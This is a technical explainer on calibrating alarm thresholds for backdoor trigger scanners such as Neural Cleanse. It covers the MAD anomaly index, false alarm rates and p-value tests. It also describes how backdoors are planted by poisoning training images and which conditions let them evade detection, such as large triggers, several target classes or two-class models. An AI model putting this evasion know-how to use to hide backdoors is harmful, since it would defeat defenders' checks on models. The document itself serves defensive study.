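# Setting the alarm threshold of backdoor trigger scanners: outlier tests and clean reference models

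## What a trigger scanner measures and why it needs a threshold

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as a list of digits, people's names or kinds of traffic sign. A backdoored (or trojaned) model labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in a picture, it returns a label chosen by an attacker, called the target class. A clean model was trained without a planted backdoor. A trigger scanner is a program that tries to tell whether a finished classifier is backdoored or clean.

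Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how easily an attacker can build a backdoored model. They trained a traffic-sign detector with three classes (stop, speed limit, warning) on ordinary pictures plus copies with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They labelled the stop signs in these copies as speed limits. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on unaltered pictures, so a customer who tested it on ordinary held-out pictures would not notice the backdoor. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

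In that attack, the sticker changed only how stop signs were classified. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) planted a broader backdoor, in which a sticker makes the classifier assign any sign to one target class. Their classifier distinguished 43 German traffic signs. About one training picture in ten carried a white 4×4 square in the bottom right corner and was labeled as the target class. After training, the classifier assigned 97.40% of test signs with the square to the target class. Its accuracy on normal signs was 96.51%, against 96.83% for an otherwise identical model trained on clean data.

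The defender is whoever receives the finished model, such as a company that outsourced the training or someone who downloaded a network to adapt it. Defenders can run the model and compute its gradients, and they have some correctly labelled clean pictures. They do not have the training data, so they cannot search it for stickers. They also don't know whether the model has a backdoor or, if it does, what the trigger and target class are. A fairly small number of clean pictures can be enough. Wang and colleagues' scanner distinguished six backdoored models from their clean counterparts both with the full training set and with only half of each test set. For a face recogniser covering 65 people, half the test set was 325 pictures, about five per person.

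### Trigger inversion

The defender's pictures contain no trigger, so the scanner has to construct one. Trigger inversion does this by using optimisation to search, one class at a time, for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify pictures of the other classes as that class. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds of a detection programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. The paper is the programme's final report.

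Neural Cleanse, the scanner that Wang and colleagues built, begins with a formula for pasting a pattern onto a picture $x$:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

The indices $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position, and $c$ gives its colour channel. The pattern $\Delta$ is an image of the same size as $x$ and holds the trigger's colours. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. Values in between blend the two. Zeros and ones are enough to describe a real sticker, but the in-between values let gradient descent grow or shrink the mask gradually.

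For a candidate class $y_t$ and a classifier $f$, the scanner then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

over the clean pictures. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier gives $y_t$ a high probability. The term $\lVert m \rVert_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of all the mask values, and its value at the end of the search is the trigger norm. For a hard-edged sticker it is simply the number of pixels covered. The weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms: too high, and the search returns a tiny pattern that forces nothing; too low, and the pattern works but sprawls over the picture. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the run so that the pattern misclassifies more than 99% of the clean pictures. Every class therefore has to clear the same bar, and without that the norms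 would not be comparable.

Each run yields the norm for one label, so scanning the traffic-sign model takes 43 runs. Scan time grows with the number of labels. Scanning a face recogniser with 1,283 people took 5.2 hours on a single graphics card. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping the runs early and finishing only those for the suspicious classes and a random sample of the rest.

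A backdoor's target class should have a low norm. If a 16-pixel sticker already forces every picture into class $t$, the smallest pattern that does so cannot be larger than 16 pixels. The bound is slightly loose in practice, because the planted sticker worked on 97.40% of signs while inversion requires more than 99%, and gradient descent may not find the true minimum. On the traffic-sign model, the search returned a norm of 14.71. The norm can also be far smaller than that of the attacker's trigger, because the search looks for the smallest pattern that sets off the backdoor, which may differ from the planted one. In two face recognisers that another research group had backdoored by retuning particular neurons, the recovered patterns were several times smaller than the planted ones and sat in a different part of the picture.

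Wang and colleagues also need the norms of all the other classes to be much larger, and no theorem guarantees this. This weaker half of the argument assumes that the attacker keeps the trigger small to avoid notice and that inputs are hard to force into clean classes.

### Why a norm means little by itself

Inversion finds a forcing pattern for every class of every model, whether the model is clean or backdoored. For example, if the mask is 1 everywhere and $\Delta$ is a good photograph of a stop sign, every input is replaced by that photograph, and even a clean model will classify it as a stop sign. This pattern covers every pixel, so its norm is 1,024 for a 32×32 picture, and the optimiser will nearly always find a pattern with a smaller norm. The defender therefore has to decide how small a norm is suspicious.

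A fixed number of pixels does not work as the threshold. The table lists the planted and recovered triggers of the six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues scanned. The last column divides the recovered trigger's norm by the number of pixels in the image.

| Backdoored model | Classes | Image size | Planted trigger norm | Recovered trigger norm | Recovered norm as share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
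| Handwritten digits | 10 | 28×28 | 16 | 12.00 | 1.5% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 32×32 | 16 | 14.71 | 1.4% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 55×47 | 25 | 22.79 | 0.9% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 224×224 | 576 | 171.11 | 0.3% |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 224×224 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.6% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 224×224 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 1.1% |

A cutoff of 20 pixels catches the first two models and misses the other four. A cutoff of 600 catches all six, but 600 pixels is three quarters of a digit image, so the scanner would also flag almost any clean digit classifier.

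Measuring triggers as a share of the image brings the six closer together, but clean models can have triggers in the same range. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a search of untampered networks for patterns that behave like backdoors. In a standard downloadable VGG16 image classifier, a patch of about 22×22 pixels sent 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to a single class. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, which is in the middle of the range in the column above and a fifth of the share covered by a trigger that an attacker had planted in another ImageNet model (4.6%). The comparison is rough because the patch was held to a lower success rate than 99%. The search found at least one such natural backdoor in each of 56 downloaded models, but that count includes language models and triggers that alter the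 whole image, so it does not show that every clean image classifier has a tiny patch of this kind.

A scanner can judge whether a class's trigger norm is small only by comparing it with something else. It can compare the class with the other classes of the same model. Neural Cleanse does this with the anomaly index, which measures how far a class's norm lies from the median norm. This requires only the suspect model, but it assumes that most classes carry no backdoor and that their norms are reasonably alike. The defender can instead run the same inversion on reference models, which are models of known status that the defender has trained or collected, and compare their scores with the suspect model's. Training reference models takes time, and they help only as far as they resemble the model under test.

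### Two kinds of error, and two causes

Whichever comparison it uses, the scanner gives the model a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Higher scores are treated as more suspicious here, so a norm needs its sign flipped. A false positive is a clean model that the scanner flags, and a false negative is a backdoored model that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the scanner flags. Raising the threshold lowers that rate but lets more backdoored models through.

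This report counts errors per model rather than per class. On the YouTube face recogniser, Neural Cleanse flagged the real target class and 23 classes that were not targets. Those 23 flags were wrong, but the model did contain a backdoor, so flagging the model was correct.

Small experiments give little information about the false positive rate. Neural Cleanse raised no alarm on the clean counterparts of the six backdoored models, but the two face recognisers with 2,622 classes share one clean original, so only five of the clean models were distinct. A scanner that wrongly flagged 45% of clean models would still raise no false alarm on five of them about one time in twenty.

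The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 100% means that every backdoored model scores above every clean one, while random guessing gives 50%.

A scanner can fail because its threshold is badly set or because its scores rank models badly, so a good value of either the false positive rate or the AUC does not guarantee a good value of the other. Suppose three clean models score 1.0, 1.4 and 1.9, three backdoored models score 2.3, 2.6 and 3.5, and the threshold is 4. The scanner misses every backdoor, but its AUC is 100% because every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one. This is a threshold failure, and lowering the threshold to 2.1 fixes it. Now suppose the clean models score 1.0, 2.4 and 3.0 instead. Only six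 of the nine pairs of a backdoored and a clean model are in the right order, so the AUC is 67%. A threshold low enough to catch all three backdoored models also flags two of the clean ones, and a threshold high enough to flag no clean models misses two of the backdoored ones. Recalibration cannot fix this ranking failure, so the defender needs a better score.

The IARPA programme's leaderboard at first graded detectors by the cross-entropy between their predicted probability of a backdoor and the truth. Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were often right at a threshold of 0.5, but their probabilities were badly calibrated and the metric penalised confident mistakes very heavily. Teams spent their time on calibration and learned to clip their outputs away from 0 and 1. The programme then made AUC its main metric. AUC is sensible for ranking research methods, but it does not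 tell somebody judging a single purchased model where to set the threshold.

When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more and more classes of a traffic-sign model, Neural Cleanse's anomaly index became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had one. In the run whose trigger norms they plot, every backdoored class still had a smaller norm than every clean class, so a cutoff between the two groups would have separated them. The index failed because it compares each class with the model's own classes, and too many of those had backdoors for the target classes to stand out.

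Enlarging the trigger makes a backdoor harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues grew the white square from 4×4 to 16×16, a quarter of the picture, the norm of the recovered trigger grew too. Beyond 14×14, the target class's norm blended in with those of the innocent classes, and no cutoff on the norm could separate them. The largest trigger the scanner can catch depends on how much an image must change to be forced into an innocent class. It is up to 39% of the image on the YouTube faces but only 18% on the digits. Wang and colleagues point out that people notice large triggers more easily. That is true of white squares, but not of the natural reflections in *Pick your Poison* (2023), which barely change how a picture looks and still have a large L1 norm.

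Ranking can also fail when a clean model has a small trigger. The VGG16 patch is smaller than many planted triggers, so a scanner that scores models by their smallest trigger would rank that clean network as more suspicious than many backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. Detectors kept reacting to ordinary misclassification and to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool an untampered network. The organisers tried to make their test models accurate and robust, partly to distinguish real backdoors from these other errors.

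The score can also miss a backdoor whose trigger works only on some source classes, as the Post-it did on stop signs. A search for one pattern that forces every class into the target may then find nothing unusually small. Wang and colleagues instead run the inversion for each pair of source and target classes, and this found a backdoor of this kind that they had planted in a digit classifier. For 43 traffic sign classes, it takes 1,806 runs instead of 43.

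## The median absolute deviation index step by step

After trigger inversion, Neural Cleanse has one trigger norm for each of the model's $K$ classes, $L_1, \dots, L_K$. It finds their median $\tilde L$, measures how far each norm lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. This second median is the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_k\, \lvert L_k - \tilde L \rvert$$

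The anomaly index of class $k$ is the class's own distance from the median, divided by the MAD times a constant:

$$a_k = \frac{\lvert L_k - \tilde L \rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

Wang and colleagues treat a class as the target of a backdoor if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. The index of the class with the smallest norm is the score of the whole model, so one suspicious class is enough to raise the alarm.

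### A worked example

The published Neural Cleanse code includes a backdoored traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes. For this model the code prints a median norm of 64.47, a MAD of 13.24 and an anomaly index of 3.65. It flags only class 33, whose norm is 16.12. The index follows from the other three numbers:

$$\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = \frac{48.35}{13.24} = 3.65$$

The printed MAD of 13.24 already includes the factor 1.4826, so this calculation does not apply it again. The raw MAD is 13.24 / 1.4826, or about 8.93.

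The numbers confirm that the printed MAD already includes the factor 1.4826. To six decimals, the norm of class 33 is 16.117647 and the median is 64.466667. These are 4,110 and 16,439 steps of 1/255, the difference between neighbouring brightness values in an 8-bit image. With 43 classes, the median is one of the norms and the raw MAD is the difference between two norms, so the raw MAD must also be a whole number of steps. The printed MAD of 13.238736 is 3,375.88 steps, but dividing it by 1.4826 gives 2,277.00.

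Overlooking this and multiplying the printed MAD by 1.4826 again gives an index of 2.46, and leaving the constant out altogether gives 5.41. All three values are above 2, but for a weaker backdoor, the convention could determine whether the index exceeds 2. Rousseeuw (2019) warns readers of his *Robust Statistics* lecture slides to check whether their software includes such constants.

On this model, a cutoff of 2 corresponds to a norm of 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38 pixels out of 1,024. The scanner flags any class it can force with a smaller pattern. This threshold applies only to this model, because another model will have a different median and MAD.

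### The constant, the small end and the cutoff

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying the MAD by the constant 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 therefore gives an estimate of the standard deviation. An index of 3.65 then means that the norm of class 33 lies 3.65 estimated standard deviations from the median.

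That conversion is exact only for normally distributed norms, and trigger norms can't be exactly normal because a norm is never negative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is asymmetric, but they cite Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux's *Alternatives to the median absolute deviation* (1993) for the claim that the MAD works anyway. They also say that a value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier, which is not the same as a 5% false positive rate for whole models.

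The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of the deviation, so in the example a class with a norm of 112.82 would have the same index as class 33. Inputs are unusually hard to force into such a class, which doesn't suggest a backdoor, so the scanner ignores outliers above the median.

Because the scanner flags only unusually small norms, the index also has a maximum. A norm cannot be negative, so the index of a suspicious class can be at most the median divided by the scaled MAD. For the traffic-sign model this maximum is 64.47 / 13.24 = 4.87, and a one-pixel trigger would score 4.79. If a model's norms vary so much that the scaled MAD exceeds half the median, the maximum falls below the threshold of 2, and the scanner cannot raise an alarm however small the trigger is.

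### Why the median and not the mean

The more familiar outlier test, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, can miss an outlier because the outlier itself shifts the mean towards it and inflates the standard deviation. Rousseeuw illustrates this with the logarithms of ten people's incomes. Nine lie between 9.52 and 10.47, and the tenth is 15.21. Adding the tenth person raises the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68, so the tenth income lies only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. The classical rule flags values beyond 3 and therefore misses this obvious outlier. The median moves only from 9.96 to 9.98, and the anomaly index formula gives the tenth person a score of about 24.

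The classical rule flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Among $n$ values, none can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.85 for $n = 10$. The rule therefore can't flag any class of a digit classifier, which has only ten classes.

In a trigger scan, a harmless class with an unusually large norm can also hide the target class. Suppose a ten-class model has a target class with a norm of 12 and eight ordinary classes with norms of 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 70 and 74. The table shows the results when the tenth class has a norm of 80 and when it has a norm of 300.

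| | Hardest class at 80 | Hardest class at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.6 | 80.6 |
| Standard deviation | 18.7 | 79.0 |
| Target class, standard deviations below the mean | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Median | 61 | 61 |
| MAD × 1.4826 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Target class, anomaly index | 4.4 | 4.4 |

If the index used the mean and standard deviation, one class that happens to be hard to force would be enough to hide the backdoor. The median and the MAD depend only on the values in the middle of the ranking, so they are the same whether the hardest class scores 80 or 300.

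Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown value, the share of the data that must be replaced by arbitrary values before an estimate can be pushed without limit. It is effectively 0% for the mean and the standard deviation, since replacing a single value is enough, and 50% for the median and the MAD. Wang and colleagues base their choice on this resilience, for which they cite Frank Hampel's 1974 article on robust estimation.

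The index can fail well before half the classes have backdoors, even though the median and MAD have a breakdown value of 50%. It became unreliable beyond 8 of 43 classes on the traffic-sign model, 3 of 10 on the digit model, 375 of 1,283 on the YouTube faces model and 24 of 65 on the PubFig faces model, which are limits of 19% to 37%. The median and MAD remain finite up to 50%, but they shift well before that. Suppose the clean classes' norms are normally distributed and every target class lies 3.65 standard deviations below their median. If 8 of 43 classes are targets, the median moves down, the MAD grows by about a third, and each target's index drops to about 2.5. With 13 targets, it drops to about 1.7, below the cutoff.

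The MAD resists outliers but is less precise than the standard deviation on clean, normally distributed data. Rousseeuw gives its efficiency on such data as 37%, so it needs about 2.7 times as many values to give an equally precise estimate. In 1993, Rousseeuw and Croux proposed an alternative, $Q_n$, which uses the distances between pairs of values and needs no median. It also has a breakdown value of 50%, and its efficiency is 82%. Neural Cleanse still uses the MAD. When a model has ten classes, the MAD is typically off by something like a third, and this error carries over directly to the index.

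### The original test

Wang and colleagues computed the index for six backdoored models, with 10 to 2,622 classes, and for their clean originals. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The same was true when they ran the inversion on test images instead of training images.

Any cutoff from 2 to 3 would have classified every model correctly because of the gap between the two groups. The experiment supports using the index as a score, but it gives no reason to prefer a cutoff of 2 to, say, 2.8. Repeating the experiment on test pictures added no new models, so the evidence on false alarms still comes from five clean models.

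In further trials, Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in the digit, traffic-sign, YouTube and PubFig models, and the index exceeded the cutoff in all four. On traffic signs, the scanner also detected triangular and checkerboard triggers. They then gave one traffic-sign model nine triggers for the same target class, each a white square in a different position. A single scan recovered only one of the nine, which is enough to raise an alarm but not to repair the model. After three rounds of scanning and retraining, each of the nine triggers worked less than 5% of the time. These trials add evidence on missed backdoors but almost none on false alarms, because all the new models contained backdoors.

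### A cheaper index for models with many classes

Wang and colleagues estimate that a full scan of the face recognisers with 2,622 people can take up to 17 days. The shortcut they tested on the YouTube face recogniser relies on gradient descent finding a rough version of each trigger within a few iterations and then mostly refining it.

The shortcut first runs the inversion for all classes at once, a few iterations at a time, and ranks the classes by their current norms. After each iteration, the scanner compares the 100 classes with the smallest norms with the 100 from the iteration before. When more than 50 classes have stayed on the list for 10 iterations in a row, it ends this stage. On the YouTube model, the true target class's rank stabilized after about 12 iterations. The scanner then finishes the inversion for the 100 shortlisted classes and 100 others chosen at random.

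The random classes are for estimating the median and the MAD. The shortlist is unsuitable for this because it contains the classes that are easiest to force. Its median would be too low, so a target class would look less unusual compared with the shortlist than with all the model's classes.

The early stage took 35 minutes and the second stage 44 minutes, together about 75% less time than the full scan. The index was 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full scan. Such close agreement is partly luck. If the norms are roughly normally distributed, a MAD estimated from 100 classes typically has an error of about 12%, which would move an index of 3.9 by almost half a point. An error of that size would not change the verdict on this model, whose index is far above 2, but it could for a model near the cutoff. The published results for the two recognisers with 2,622 classes and for their clean original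 already use this shortcut.

### Use as a baseline in 2025

More than six years after Neural Cleanse was published, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) still used it as one of five well-known baselines and followed the original implementation closely. One paper cannot establish how common such comparisons are. According to the paper, later detectors also compute one number per class and look for an outlier, but the number may be something other than the trigger norm, such as how far the model's score for one class can rise above its scores for all the others.

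Their experiments also include more clean models than the original test. On each of three picture collections, they trained ten clean models and ran every scanner five times on each model, with different random starting points. Neural Cleanse had a false positive rate of 28% on CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), 38% on traffic signs and 90% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday objects. These rates are rough because each is based on only ten models, but they are far above the zero false alarms of 2019.

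Yang and colleagues also trained ten backdoored models for each of a range of attacks, and made detection hard by poisoning only as many training pictures as each attack needed to work. For the sticker attack of Gu and colleagues, with every class as a source, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor and its target class in 90% of the runs on CIFAR-10, 72% on traffic signs and 100% on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet result helps little if the defender does not already know that the model has a backdoor, because the scanner also raised an alarm on nine out of ten clean runs.

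## Why a cutoff of 2 does not give a 5% false alarm rate

Wang and colleagues attach a probability of more than 95% to an anomaly index above 2. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, which they take to mean that each is infected with a probability of more than 99.7%. Later papers repeat the claim about whole models. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes any model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to be backdoored. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues), a scanner that trains one network to generate triggers for all classes, equates the same cutoff with a significance level of 0.05.

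These percentages come from the normal distribution, in which 95.4% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre and 99.7% within three. They give the probability that an ordinary value falls within those limits. The probability that an extreme value indicates a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose one in ten scanned models is backdoored, and the scanner catches all of those but also flags 21% of the clean ones, which is the rate the normal distribution predicts for clean ten-class models at a cutoff of 2. Then only 35% of the flagged models contain a backdoor.

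### One chance per class

The scanner ignores unusually large norms, so only the lower tail matters, and 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the centre. A clean model passes only if none of its $K$ classes falls there:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1 - 0.0228)^K$$

With a cutoff of 2, the false alarm rate is then 21% for a model with 10 classes and 63% for one with 43. With 1,283 classes, an alarm is practically certain, and about 29 classes should exceed the cutoff. A 5% false alarm rate per model would require a cutoff of 2.57 for 10 classes, 3.04 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. Neural Cleanse uses 2 regardless of the number of classes.

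The calculation assumes that the norms are independent and normally distributed, that the scanner knows their exact centre and spread, and that no clean class has a naturally small norm. Independence is doubtful because the classes of a model share most of its weights, but the expected number of 29 classes does not depend on this assumption.

On the backdoored YouTube face recogniser, Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 23 classes, close to the predicted 29, but their faster two-stage scan of the same model wrongly flagged only 9. Their other face models don't fit the prediction. In a backdoored recogniser with 2,622 classes, about 60 should have crossed the cutoff, but only one did. The clean counterparts of these models, with 1,283 and 2,622 classes, both scored below 2, so none of their classes crossed the cutoff. This would almost never happen if the norms were normally distributed.

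### Skewed norms

Trigger norms cannot fall below zero but can be very large, so their distribution more plausibly has a long upper tail than a symmetric bell shape. Suppose the logarithms of a model's norms are normally distributed and two thirds of the norms lie within a factor of 1.35 of the median. A cutoff of 2 then corresponds to 41% of the median norm, and only 0.14% of clean classes fall below it. A scanner would raise a false alarm on about 6% of clean 43-class models, instead of the 63% expected if the norms themselves were normally distributed.

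The scanner looks only for unusually small norms, but large norms also inflate the MAD. This lowers the cutoff, so the scanner misses some backdoors. If two thirds of the norms lie within a factor of 1.65 of the median, the cutoff drops to 3% of the median. With a median of 64 pixels, as in the published traffic-sign model, the scanner would flag only triggers of two pixels or fewer.

Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the spread only from the classes below the median, a variant of the double MAD method. In the example with the wider spread, using the median deviation of those classes raises the cutoff from 3% of the median to 15%, or about 10 pixels. It also bases the estimate on half as many classes, which is a bigger problem when there are only ten.

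### What happens to clean models at a cutoff of 2

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) studied backdoors that become active only after someone compresses the model, and scanned clean models as a check on Neural Cleanse. At a cutoff of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of 10 clean traffic-sign classifiers with the MobileNet architecture. That is close to the predicted 63%, but with ten models the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 90%.

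The same prediction is less accurate for the clean models of Yang and colleagues. For models with 10, 43 and 40 classes, it gives false alarm rates of 21%, 63% and 60%, while they measured 28%, 38% and 90%. The formula correctly predicts that false alarms are common, but a defender cannot use it to predict the rate for a particular kind of model.

Tian and colleagues call the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and report the AUC instead. For ordinary backdoors, the AUC was 0.84 on the MobileNet traffic-sign models, where six in ten clean models failed the test, and 1.0 on ResNet-18. So the index ranked most models correctly, and much of the problem was the threshold.

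Deeper networks can also make clean and backdoored models harder to tell apart. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of four large architectures, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with a simple trigger covering 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. The gap between the clean and backdoored indices generally narrowed as the networks got deeper, and no cutoff can separate the models once that gap has closed. Each pair is a single training run, so the individual results are weak evidence.

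### Higher cutoffs

Under the same normal assumptions, the table shows how often a clean model would raise an alarm at different cutoffs.

| Cutoff | 10 classes | 43 classes | 1,283 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 5.6% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.14% | 4% |

A cutoff of 3 would still have caught all six backdoored models in the original test, but a cutoff of 4 would have missed some backdoors, including the one in the published traffic-sign model, which scores 3.65.

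*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a cutoff of 4, citing earlier work. It scans game-playing agents for backdoors triggered by a sequence of the opponent's moves. Its comparison values come from 500 runs of the suspect agent against an idle opponent, which is enough for a precise MAD. An image classifier gives only one value per class, so the cutoff is hard to carry over.

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) set the cutoff at "7-MAD", which is 4.7 on the anomaly index if it counts raw MADs. They apply it to every ordered pair of source and target classes, which makes 90 values for a ten-class model. For some trigger types they use the reciprocal of the trigger's size. The reciprocal grows without limit as the trigger shrinks, so its index, unlike a norm's, has no ceiling and can exceed a high cutoff.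 They justify 7 by saying that it easily catches all the backdoored pairs, but this does not establish how many clean models would pass.

### Two or three classes

With two classes, the index is useless at any cutoff. Qiu and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let the norms be $t_1 < t_2$. The median is their midpoint, so both norms lie $(t_2 - t_1)/2$ from it, and the MAD is that same distance. The index is then

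$$\frac{(t_2 - t_1)/2}{1.4826 \times (t_2 - t_1)/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} = 0.67$$

whatever the norms are. One class could need a single pixel and the other the entire image, and the index would still be 0.67. At a cutoff of 2 the scanner passes every two-class model, and at any cutoff below 0.67 it flags every one. The proof uses nothing about triggers, so replacing the norm with a better score does not help.

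With three classes, the index varies, but a change in the largest norm alone can remove an alarm for the smallest class. If the norms are 40, 50 and 51, their distances from the median are 10, 0 and 1, so the MAD is 1 and the index of the smallest class is 10 / 1.4826 = 6.74, a strong alarm. If the largest norm is 70 instead of 51, the distances are 10, 0 and 20, the MAD is 10, and the index is 0.67, so there is no alarm even though the smallest norm and the median are the same. In a three-class model, the scanner raises an alarm exactly when the gap below the middle norm is more than 2.97 times the gap above it.

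With three independent normal norms, the smallest falls more than 2 scaled MADs below the median 23% of the time, while the formula for known centre and spread gives 7%. Part of the difference is bias, because the scaled MAD of three normal values averages only 0.67 of the true standard deviation, and that of ten values about 0.92. The usual correction multiplies the MAD by a factor that depends on the number of values $n$, about 1.49 for three and roughly $n/(n-0.8)$ for ten or more. This corrects the average but does not remove the scatter between samples, and with three classes it lowers the false alarm rate only to 17%.

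### Several target classes and large triggers

The index can fall when a model has several target classes. In the ten-class example used earlier to compare the mean and the median, the target class had a norm of 12, the other nine had norms from 50 to 80, and the index was 4.4. If the attacker turns the smallest ordinary classes into targets one by one, with norms of 13, 14, 15 and 16, the index of the original target stays at 4.4 with two targets, then falls to 3.0 with three, 2.1 with four and 0.7 with five. With five targets, the median lies between the two groups, and every class is about equally far from it.

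In the original tests by Wang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse handled three target classes in a digit model, each with its own trigger. Chen and colleagues found a lower limit when the target classes shared one trigger. They trained digit models with 3, 5 or 7 target classes, giving each stamped training picture a label drawn at random from the set, and Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all three models. They ran Neural Cleanse on pictures reconstructed from the model because their own scanner has no access to real ones, which may have made the trigger inversion worse.

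Wang and colleagues could detect white squares of up to about 14×14 pixels on traffic signs, an area of 196 pixels, although a cutoff of 2 corresponds to only about 38 pixels on the published traffic-sign model. If the models in the two cases were alike, the scanner caught the larger squares only because inversion found much smaller patterns that set off the same backdoor. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Neural Cleanse missed a smaller square of 12×12 pixels, and also one of 2×2. A tiny trigger should be the easiest to detect with this index, so the inversion probably went wrong on the 2×2 square.

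### A p-value that allows for the number of classes

Other detectors drop the fixed cutoff. They fit a probability distribution, called the null distribution, to the model's own scores and compute how unlikely the most extreme score would be if the model were clean. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) is an early example, designed for backdoors triggered by faint patterns across the whole picture. For each of the $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of classes, the method finds the smallest change that moves pictures from one class into the other. The score is the reciprocal of that change's size, so a backdoor gives a large value. The null is a Gamma distribution, which is right-skewed and covers positive numbers, so the scores do not need to be symmetric.

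*L-RED* (2020) has the simplest version, with one reciprocal $r_t$ per class. It sets aside the largest value, $r_{\max}$, fits a Gamma distribution $G$ to the others and computes

$$pv = 1 - G(r_{\max})^K$$

$G(r_{\max})$ is the probability that one clean class stays below the observed maximum, and $G(r_{\max})^K$ is the probability that all $K$ classes do. The test uses the same calculation that gave 21% and 63% above. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is below a chosen level such as 0.05, and that level should then be the false positive rate for the whole model.

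With few classes, the detector's false alarm rate is above its nominal level. It leaves out the largest score when it fits the null distribution, even if the model is clean, so the fitted distribution is too narrow and the largest score looks less likely than it is. The false alarm rate can be calculated exactly if clean scores follow an exponential distribution, which the 2019 paper names as another possible null, and the detector fits that distribution. In that case, at a nominal level of 5%, the rate is 16% for a ten-class model and 8% for a 43-class model.

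*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) avoids picking the largest value in advance. Each class $c$ takes a turn as the suspected target. The detector removes the $K-1$ scores for pairs that lead into $c$, fits the null to all the rest, and computes how surprising the largest removed score is:

$$pv_c = 1 - G_c(r_{c,\max})^{K-1}$$

In a clean model, each $pv_c$ should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The smallest of $K$ such values tends to be small by chance, so the final p-value is $1 - (1 - pv_{\min})^K$. For ten classes, each fit uses 81 scores instead of 9. Removing a whole column of pairs also keeps the other scores of a single true target out of the null. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021), which studies classifiers of 3D shapes, excludes more than the largest score, because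 excluding only that one biases the null when a target has several source classes.

All of these tests assume that the clean scores are independent draws from one distribution of roughly the chosen shape. They also need enough classes to fit that distribution, and two are too few. If an attacker plants backdoors with several targets, some of the backdoored classes' scores are included in the fit and distort the null distribution, much as they distort the MAD.

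*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse) instead scores each class by its maximum margin. The margin of a class is its raw output, before conversion to probabilities, minus the highest raw output of any other class. For each class, MM-BD starts from several random inputs, optimises each to make the margin as large as possible, and keeps the largest result. A backdoor gives its target class an unusually large maximum margin, so MM-BD runs an unsupervised outlier test on the $K$ maximum margins to decide whether the model has a backdoor.

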